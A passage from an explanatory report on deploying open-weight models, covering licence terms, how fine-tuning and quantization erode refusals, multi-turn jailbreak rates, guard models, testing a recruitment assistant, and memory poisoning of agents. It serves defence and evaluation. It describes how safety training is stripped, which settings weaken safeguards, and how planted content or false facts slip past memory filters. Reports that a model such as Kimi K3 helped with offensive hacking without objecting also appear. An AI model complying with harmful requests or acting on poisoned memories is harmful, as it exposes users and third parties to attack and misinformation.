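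Renting a model can bring stricter terms than downloading it. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi. The Kimi K3 licence has no such rule.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

In many countries, the law adds promises to a sales contract, such as that the goods are of reasonable quality and suit the buyer's stated purpose. A warranty disclaimer removes these promises, and a liability clause stops the licensee from claiming its losses from the licensor. If the recruitment assistant confused two candidates and an agency demanded its money back, the firm would have to pay the refund itself, even if the fault was in the original weights. Kimi K3's licence also disclaims any promise that the model doesn't infringe other people's copyright.

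These clauses don't bind a candidate. A licence generally binds only those who accept it, and Kimi K3's is addressed to "the Licensee", meaning a person who obtains a copy. The candidate never obtained a copy or agreed to anything, so the disclaimer can't remove any claim the law gives them. Whether they have a claim against the developer, the firm or the agency depends on liability law.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses if somebody else sues them, can still determine who pays. Under Apache 2.0, a company that gives its customers its own warranty must cover the developer for any claims that result from that warranty. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 goes much further and requires the licensee to cover Meta against any third party's claim arising from the licensee's use of the model. If the recruitment firm had built on Llama 3.1 and a candidate sued Meta, the firm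 could have to cover Meta's losses. For a small firm, this clause may matter more than the list of prohibited uses.

### Licence labels from dataset to application

A developer can grant only the rights it has, and a model's licence label is little guide to the rights to its training data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. They took the links between datasets and models from Hugging Face's metadata and searched GitHub for code that used those models. They sorted the licence labels into categories, counting an empty, "unknown" or "other" label as unknown.

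In 91,067 chains, or 39%, a component with an unknown licence led to one with a definite licence. For example, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used by 1,656 applications, has an Apache 2.0 label. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. Three others have licences that require anything derived from them to keep the same terms, which the Apache label does not reflect.

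Across the 87,639 chains from dataset to application in which every item had a known licence, permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time, while every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Licences written for AI models, including RAILs and Llama's, survived the step from model to application in only 4.2% of cases. StarCoder's licence label was missing from 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and had a known licence.

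This does not prove that 314 programmers broke the licence. An application on GitHub may contain only a line of code that downloads the model, so an MIT label can correctly describe the programmer's own code while StarCoder's terms still apply to the weights. But somebody who reads only that label won't learn about the restrictions and may break them unknowingly.

Counting chains also gives popular items a lot of weight. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. One tenth of the unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence used a dataset without one, so clarifying the rights to a few datasets could help many applications.

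Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, not full legal texts, and some models labelled "other" may have a deliberate custom licence. The study also covers only popular models that declare their training data. On Hugging Face, 7.1% of models declare their training datasets in metadata, and the rest may have better or worse licensing.

Other audits found widespread problems. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found licence compliance risks in 55.46% of 908,449 models. Even the simple duties of permissive licences often go unmet. An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that more than 96% of the permissively labelled datasets and models it examined lacked the full licence text that their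 licences require.

### Use restrictions in modified models

Restrictions can also disappear when people modify a model and publish the result. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2025. They identified 1,033,781 links between models and their modified versions, then followed 1,916 original models whose licences contained ethical-use restrictions. These had 133,812 descendants within ten successive modifications. The researchers used a program to classify whether each model's licence text still showed restrictions, and it was correct for 95% of the 200 licences they had checked.

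The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve, 2^(−*h*/1.31) after *h* steps, gives a share of about 20% after three steps. Weights carry over to each new version automatically, but the modifier has to restate the licence, and many do not.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was clear enough to tell if any restrictions applied. They counted a model as unclear if its licence was missing, if it combined models with conflicting terms, or if the licence of an earlier version was missing. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20% of models are clear. They found it at seven steps, where only 9% were clear.

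For most integrators, the first step probably matters more than the full seven. Only 38% of models were clear after one step, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models modified two or more times account for just 7% of downloads. The study covers one website at one point in time, so it can't show whether the problem is getting worse. It measures what people can find out from public records, not what the law requires, so a restriction may still apply after every trace of it has disappeared from the model's page.

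Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that every model must declare a licence. When the rule fixed 75% of the missing licences, the horizon moved from seven steps to an average of about 20. The simulation gave a restrictive licence to any model with no earlier licence to inherit, which makes the record clear but doesn't recover what the original creator wanted.

### Enforcement and the case for restrictions

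No public court decision appears to have enforced a use restriction in an open-weight licence against an integrator, though some disputes may have been settled privately. Developers may never learn that someone has broken the terms with a downloaded copy. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and a company that got the model from someone who modified it could argue that it never agreed to the developer's terms.

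The closest cases concern other kinds of obligation. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 Milan ruling that breaching an ordinary software licence ended the permission it gave and made commercial distribution copyright infringement. A court might treat a model licence the same way if copyright covers the weights. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, approved by a judge in July 2026, concerned pirated books, not model licence terms. *Output derivatives clause*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, complains that the software company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. That would at most breach the display rule, and only if Cursor exceeded the size thresholds and had no separate agreement with Moonshot.

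Enforcement could also create problems. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wants governments to monitor whether Chinese developers use their licences abusively against licensees. It also expects those developers to face pressure to adopt standard responsible-AI terms if they want access to Western markets.

Use restrictions can be useful even if nobody enforces them in court. Integrators can learn from them which uses the developer considers dangerous, and a repository can cite them as a reason to remove a modified model whose publisher ignores them. They can also serve as a standard of conduct, because a company that does something the licence expressly forbids will find it harder to claim it wasn't warned. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) accepts that RAILs help to express such expectations but concludes that they can't control harm on their own. The studies of labels and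 modified models especially weaken the claim that restrictions warn integrators, since many integrators will never see them.

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or controlled access in addition to a licence. An integrator can often do this more easily than the developer. The recruitment firm could forbid agencies to reject candidates without human review, check its logs for signs of violations, and suspend the accounts of agencies that break the rule.

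## How much of the developer's safety training survives in the product?

The refusals that a developer trains into a model come with the weights and need no extra software, but the recruitment firm can unknowingly weaken them when it adapts the model to recruitment.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns from text that includes harmful material. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Usually people or other models also compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone modifying the model can't keep that tendency separate while changing the rest.

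Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log *p*(answer | request) over the training examples, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. This average doesn't cover harmful requests unless the modifier includes some in the examples. If every example shows an assistant doing as it is told, the model may learn to comply more generally.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning still recognises harmful requests, but this recognition no longer controls its reply. In one fine-tuned model, starting every reply with a fixed apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, even though the apology gave the model no information about harm. In another, the same method reduced the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%. The researchers also copied the final layer's internal values from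 the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because copying those values is close to copying the original model's answer.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first well-known demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Guo and colleagues used the same harmful instructions with a different AI judge and only 100 training examples.

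| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples from Alpaca | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
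| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples from Dolly | 6.2% | 66.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 examples from Alpaca | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 examples from Dolly | 7.3% | 73.6% | Guo and colleagues |

The training settings probably explain much of why 100 examples did more damage than a whole dataset. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 with the recommended settings, in one pass and in batches of 128, whereas Guo and colleagues made five passes in batches of 20, with larger adjustments at each step. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger adjustments and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

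The harsh settings also damaged general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a firm that checked its product's quality would probably notice. Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, which would be much easier to overlook. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent harmful answers. A version of Llama trained on 10,000 additional safety examples went from 0% harmful answers to 59.6%.

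Many small firms use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and Qwen 4.5%, both slightly below their starting rates. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 9.1%. Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so a check of quality alone would have missed the change. Both models are several generations old and small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

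Screening the training data for offensive content does little to prevent this, because harmless examples pass the filter, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. Choosing examples by their effect on the model may work better. *DataShield* (2026) ranked training examples by how far they pushed a model towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals on several tests. Guo and colleagues had less success with two other selection methods. With the more effective one, 52.7% of Llama's answers were still harmful after training on the 100 examples rated least risky, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

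Restoring a model's refusals after fine-tuning takes fewer safety examples than preserving them during it. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, adding ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. In one case the repair lowered a reading comprehension score by more than ten points. When Qi and colleagues instead mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell only from 31.8% to about 20%. The recruitment firm could use both methods, but restoring a model's refusal to help with fraud does not necessarily make it fairer or less likely to disclose confidential information.

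A firm can also inherit the problem by downloading a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes companies that must decide whether to deploy, block or repair such models without full information about how their creators trained them. Some creators remove refusals on purpose and often label the result "abliterated". CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that the abliterated models in a counter-terrorism benchmark had almost no guardrails.

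### Quantization

Storing each weight with fewer bits, known as quantization, can also change how a model behaves. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of these versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of the text stayed within two points of the original or improved. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

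The format mattered a great deal, so the number of bits per weight is a poor guide on its own. Seven of the nine versions with a hidden loss were among the 11 in AWQ and GPTQ, two common four-bit formats. In GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, none of the 16 versions with five or more bits per weight had such a loss. Neither did any of the six four-bit GGUF versions, although Kadadekar rejected one of them on other grounds.

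AI judges scored the replies, but a second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of them and confirmed all the hidden losses. Other research is less consistent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites evidence that moderate quantization may help a model resist manipulation and that larger models change less. It also notes that few studies cover languages other than English. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. However, *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites faults that appear only after four-bit quantization, which tests of the full-precision model can't detect.

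An integrator can reduce the uncertainty by using files that the developer quantized, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3. If the recruitment firm quantizes its fine-tuned model, nobody else will have tested the result.

### The system prompt and other settings

A system prompt is the standing instruction that an integrator places before every conversation, such as "You help recruiters assess applications". Changing it can change what the model refuses, even though the weights stay the same. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of 330 instructions before any fine-tuning, a range of about 6 to 18 answers. They attribute the difference to the system prompts. For Llama-2 the rate never exceeded 0.6%. These are old models, and direct measurements on newer ones are scarce.

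An integrator who turns off a model's reasoning mode to get faster replies could lose protection against attacks without changing the weights or the prompt. When Cisco tested xAI's closed model Grok 4.1 Fast in long conversations, attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026).

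*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a filter on, to the official weights on another host, with both off. The comparison shows an integrator what it could lose by moving between two realistic setups, but it can't separate the filter's effect from that of reasoning.

### How open models compare in long conversations

Developers often publish refusal rates for single requests, but people use products like the recruitment assistant over many messages. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for Cisco in November 2025. They sent each model 1,024 separate prompts and had another AI model hold longer conversations with it. They counted an attack as successful if the tested model produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private or otherwise broke its safety rules.

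| Model | Single prompts | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold, though its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Gemma was among the weaker models on single prompts but the strongest in conversations. Cisco credits Google's emphasis on safety, but this Gemma has only one billion parameters, and a model that small may be worse at following a long exchange. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Cisco has a commercial interest in such findings and an AI judge decided which attacks had succeeded.

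Academic work supports the general pattern. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply.

Closed models have the same weakness. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems*. SiliconANGLE reports that the success rate of attacks in long conversations ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2% on single prompts to 11.2% in long conversations, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. The best closed models did clearly better than the open ones Cisco had tested six months earlier, but some did about as badly as the worst open ones. Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would include seven of the eight open models.

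Developers have since replaced most of the open models in the table. Cisco adds new models to a public leaderboard that covers both kinds of test. Government testers have also examined newer open models, but on narrower subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

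CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without added filters, but tested the American models with their public services' filters on. The comparison is therefore fair for an integrator choosing between a bare download and a hosted service, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model better. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

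### Filtering the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but be otherwise normal.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which removed every document with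 two or more terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final phase.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Many of these questions can be guessed (picking the longest answer is right 46% of the time), so they removed the easiest to guess and added a format in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge didn't suffer noticeably.

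The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which is more relevant to an honest integrator, didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training.

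This protection has a large gap, because a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A product that searches the web or a document store can supply such passages, so filtering can't guarantee that the product lacks the information. The researchers note that a person who can search for a passage could also read it without the model. Adding their other safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, helped against supplied passages. But no combination of safeguards held when somebody both retrained the model and supplied the text.

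Filtering removes facts that appear in few documents, but it doesn't reliably remove tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with bad requests. Even for facts, the results vary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one filter had little effect when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. The paper considers it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, as Moonshot attempted with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering is nearly irrelevant to the recruitment assistant, because unfair ranking requires no rare knowledge.

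### Training that resists tampering

Some developers and researchers try to train a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a harmful ability. The results have been poor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) estimates that a few minutes of fine-tuning on dozens of examples can undo current methods. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved. They expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the amount required very large.

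Data filtering takes more retraining to undo than other methods do, but O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create.

### Guard models

The product sends a guard model a request, a reply or a whole conversation, usually with a list of prohibited categories. The guard returns a verdict such as "unsafe", often with the category that applies. Many guards also return a probability that the text is unsafe, and the integrator chooses the threshold at which the product blocks the text or sends it for human review. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text.

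Most open guards are language models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026) lists training sets that range from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard all accept categories that the integrator defines.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how often several guards made each kind of mistake, averaged over a number of tests.

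| Classifier | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 emails from the assistant contain something a guard should stop. At these rates, WildGuard would catch about nine of them but also stop about 130 harmless emails. Llama Guard 3 would stop only about 48 harmless emails but miss three or four of the ten harmful ones. If recruiters have to review 130 false alarms to find nine real problems, they may start approving everything, so the stricter guard isn't necessarily safer.

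Other tests measure F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard both catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 84.8 for WildGuard, 83.2 for NemoGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. Its own new guard scored 84.9, only 0.1 points more than WildGuard. Newer versions aren't always better. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5 at recognising harmful requests, while the older, smaller Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9 on one set of requests and 54.0 on another.

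Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a guard, so guards do little to stop a determined criminal. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that integrators can build into products. The recruitment firm has no reason to remove its own guard, and fine-tuning the main model doesn't damage the guard because its weights are separate. If the assistant stops refusing some harmful requests, the guard may still catch the results, provided that the firm gives it the whole conversation and not just the latest message.

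### Testing the recruitment assistant

The firm should run the same tests on the original model, the fine-tuned model, the quantized version and the finished product with its system prompt and guard. Testing only the finished product would reveal a problem but not which step caused it. The test cases must stay out of the fine-tuning data, or the model may learn the answers.

| Test | What the firm does | What counts as a failure |
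|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Sends several hundred improper requests, including hiring requests such as "leave out anyone who might be pregnant" | The assistant complies |
| Needless refusals | Sends ordinary CVs with alarming words, such as a nurse's work with drug users | The assistant or guard blocks them |
| Long conversations | Places the same improper requests late in sessions of ten or more messages | It complies more often than with single requests |
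| Privacy | Asks for a rejection letter to a candidate whose file mentions an illness | The letter mentions the illness |
| Accuracy | Has recruiters compare summaries with the CVs | The summary invents or omits something important |
| Ranking | Compares pairs of CVs that differ in one personal detail | One version regularly ranks higher |

Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if attacks in the most important categories succeed three percentage points more often than before. On a test of 330 requests, three points is about ten answers, so the firm should read the new failures before drawing a conclusion. Even if the assistant fails none of 300 tests, its true failure rate on similar requests could be about 1%.

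The ranking test needs the most care, and no general safety benchmark can replace it. Kadadekar's tests included BBQ, which measures stereotypes in answers to questions, but a model can do well on BBQ and still rank CVs unfairly. The firm could make two versions of each of 500 CVs, changing only the first name, with one name typical of women and the other of men. The assistant would then rank each version against the same competing applicants, in random order because a model may favour whichever CV it reads first.

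If the name makes no difference, each version should come out ahead in about half of the pairs that aren't tied. With 500 untied pairs, chance alone would keep the share between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 tests out of 20. A result of 60% for the men's names would be strong evidence of bias. The firm should repeat the test for age, ethnic origin, disability and career breaks. With many tests, one or two may fall outside the expected range by chance, and the firm should rerun those with new CVs.

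Comparing the results before and after fine-tuning helps show where a bias came from. If the original model favours men's names in 51% of pairs and the fine-tuned one in 60%, the recruiters' notes that the firm trained it on probably caused the increase. But changing a name can't reveal every kind of unfairness. The assistant might have learned to prefer certain schools or postcodes, which could disadvantage an ethnic group whatever the applicants' names. To find this, the firm would have to compare how often the assistant recommends real applicants from different groups, then check whether differences in qualifications explain any gap.

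The firm can run all these tests itself, but only the developer can provide some of the information needed to interpret the results: what the training data contained, whether it included questions from public tests, what the developer filtered out, and which kinds of request the safety training covered. Only the developer can test the versions it never released. With that information, the firm could tell whether a weakness in the original model was a known gap or a sign that the firm had set the model up wrongly. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, reported no results on the model's safeguards, according to CAISI, so a firm that builds on GLM-5.2 can compare its own results only with those of outside tests.

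## How does the product remember, and who controls that memory?

A model's weights do not change while people use it. So if a candidate withdraws on Monday, the recruitment assistant can remember this on Tuesday only if other software saved the fact as text and adds it to the model's input. The integrator has to write this software or choose a ready-made component, and so decides what information the model receives about each candidate.

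### The memory cycle

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) explains how memory components such as the open-source mem0 work. Each time new messages arrive, the product sends them to the model with a few earlier messages and any related memories, and prompts it to write a short note of what is worth keeping, such as "Candidate 214 wants part-time work". The product stores the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a recruiter later asks who could work at weekends, the product converts the question into an embedding, retrieves the notes with the closest numbers, and adds them to the model's input beside the question.

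A model may draw on retrieved memories when it writes new ones, so a mistake in one memory can pass into a later summary that no longer shows where the claim came from. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages.

"Memory" can refer to several kinds of text, which different parties design. The agent framework's developer makes many of the design choices. The framework is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act.

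| Kind of text | Example in the recruitment assistant | How long it lasts | Who designs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The question, the CV and the memories that the model reads for one reply | One request | The model developer sets the maximum length; the framework fills it |
| Conversation log | Every message between a recruiter and the assistant | Until somebody deletes it | The integrator |
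| Extracted facts | "Candidate 214 wants part-time work" | Until somebody deletes or replaces them | The memory supplier writes the default rules, which the integrator can change |
| Compaction summary | Half a page that replaces a long session | Often into later sessions | The framework author writes the instructions and sets the trigger |
| Stored procedure | The steps for preparing a shortlist | Until somebody removes it | The framework author decides whether the agent may write procedures; the integrator can switch this off |

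Frameworks also differ in how they load memories. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, another popular agent, retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. An integrator that picks Hermes for its other features has also chosen to load saved memory into every session.

### How false content gets in

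Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in persistent memory, where it can affect later sessions. An ordinary prompt injection works only while its text is in the model's input, but a poisoned memory needs to be planted only once. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can't access the memory directly or talk to the agent as a user, and can only place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a document. Anyone who applies for a job through the recruitment assistant has that much access.

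Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to its memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- A session ends or grows too long, and the agent condenses it into a summary.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

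They also identify nine weaknesses that let outsiders exploit these channels. The first two columns below use their classification, and the last is inferred from who writes each part.

| Weakness | Where it lies | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reliably tell instructions from data | Model | Developer |
| The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Model | Developer |
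| The rule about what to save is vague | Prompt | Framework author, integrator |
| The summarising instructions don't separate trusted from untrusted text | Prompt | Framework author, integrator |
| Nothing checks a memory before the agent saves it | System | Framework author, memory supplier, integrator |
| Text from all sources shares one context window | System | Framework author, integrator |
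| A long document can trigger a summary at a moment that suits the attacker | System | Framework author |
| Nothing checks a new procedure | System | Framework author, integrator |
| The agent keeps refining a bad procedure as it reuses it | System | Framework author |

The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in both. The planted content reached memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes, an average of 50.46%. Once in memory, it influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

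Both agents ran the same weights, so this difference can't come from the model. Dash and colleagues attribute it to Hermes's broader rule about what to save, its low limit for summarising (2,200 characters, about 350 words) and its automatic loading of memories. This is good evidence that the people who design and configure an agent bear much of the responsibility for memory poisoning.

Seven of the nine weaknesses lie outside the model, but that count doesn't measure how much each one matters. At least one of the two model weaknesses plays a part in five of the six attack types tested. A model that kept better track of its sources might prevent many of these attacks. The study used only one model, so it can't show how much the choice of weights matters. Still, an integrator can't repair how the weights handle sources, but it can choose a cautious framework and tighten its settings before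 the first customer uses the product.

Other memory designs have done worse. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to office assistants built on five memory systems and four models. About 98% of the planted content reached memory, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the assistant did. Most of these systems save nearly everything they receive, and the researchers worded their messages to match requests a user was likely to make.

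### Checking a memory before saving it

Dash and colleagues tested whether four filters against prompt injection would also protect a product's memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

Plain false statements are harder still to catch. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) used a standard memory test in which the answers to questions are buried in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in normal conversation. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all memories, yet they cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The memory product's four-stage filter, which had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, blocked none of the false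 memories. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect that a number in it is wrong. The product belongs to Karunanidhi's company, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Checks that also cover the source and likely effect of a memory work better. Torres and colleagues had a model score each proposed memory before the assistant saved it. Their strictest version used a seven-point checklist and a second model to look for signs that someone had manipulated the first. It let through about 15% of the planted content with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding another check at retrieval kept the overall attack success rate below 12%. The checks reduced usefulness by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the assistant's answers with reference answers.

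The recruitment firm should be cautious about relying on these results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model quantized to four bits, the strictest check let through 77% of the planted content, and some versions blocked many legitimate memories too. The retrieval check reduced the attack success rate to 20%. A firm that runs a small model to save money may therefore need a larger one for the checks. The simulated attackers also didn't know about the checks or try to get around them.

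A simpler version of the check has a gap that matters for CVs. It calculates a memory's vulnerability as *t* × (1 − *o*), where *t* is high for instructions and 0 for facts, and *o* is high for sources that the assistant can identify and trust. If the scoring model classifies a statement as a fact, its vulnerability is 0 however doubtful the source, so a false claim from a stranger would pass as long as it seemed useful.

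### Labelling the source

Every text reaches the product from a known source (a recruiter, a CV or a website), so the product can label each memory with its source without determining whether the content is true. The right way to use the label is less obvious.

Karunanidhi's product uses the label to rank memories. Each memory's score is its similarity to the question times a weight *w*ₛ, plus its level of trust times a weight *w*ₜ. The trust level is 0.7 higher for a memory from inside the organisation than for one from outside, so the inside memory ranks higher unless the outside one's similarity is greater by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the product's original weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this limit is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. Source ranking therefore made no measurable difference,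 with accuracy at 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But Karunanidhi then ran a test with no attack, in which the correct answers came from outside sources. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the product no longer retrieved any of them.

A recruitment assistant would have this problem, because CVs come from outside and are often the only source of information about a candidate. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from outside sources, though he hasn't tested this. The firm could also use the label to restrict what each source may write about. For example, its software could let text from a CV create memories only about the person who sent it. The assistant would lose some true information, such as an applicant's remark that a training centre has closed, but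 the rule would hold however convincing the text was.

### Outdated facts and expiry

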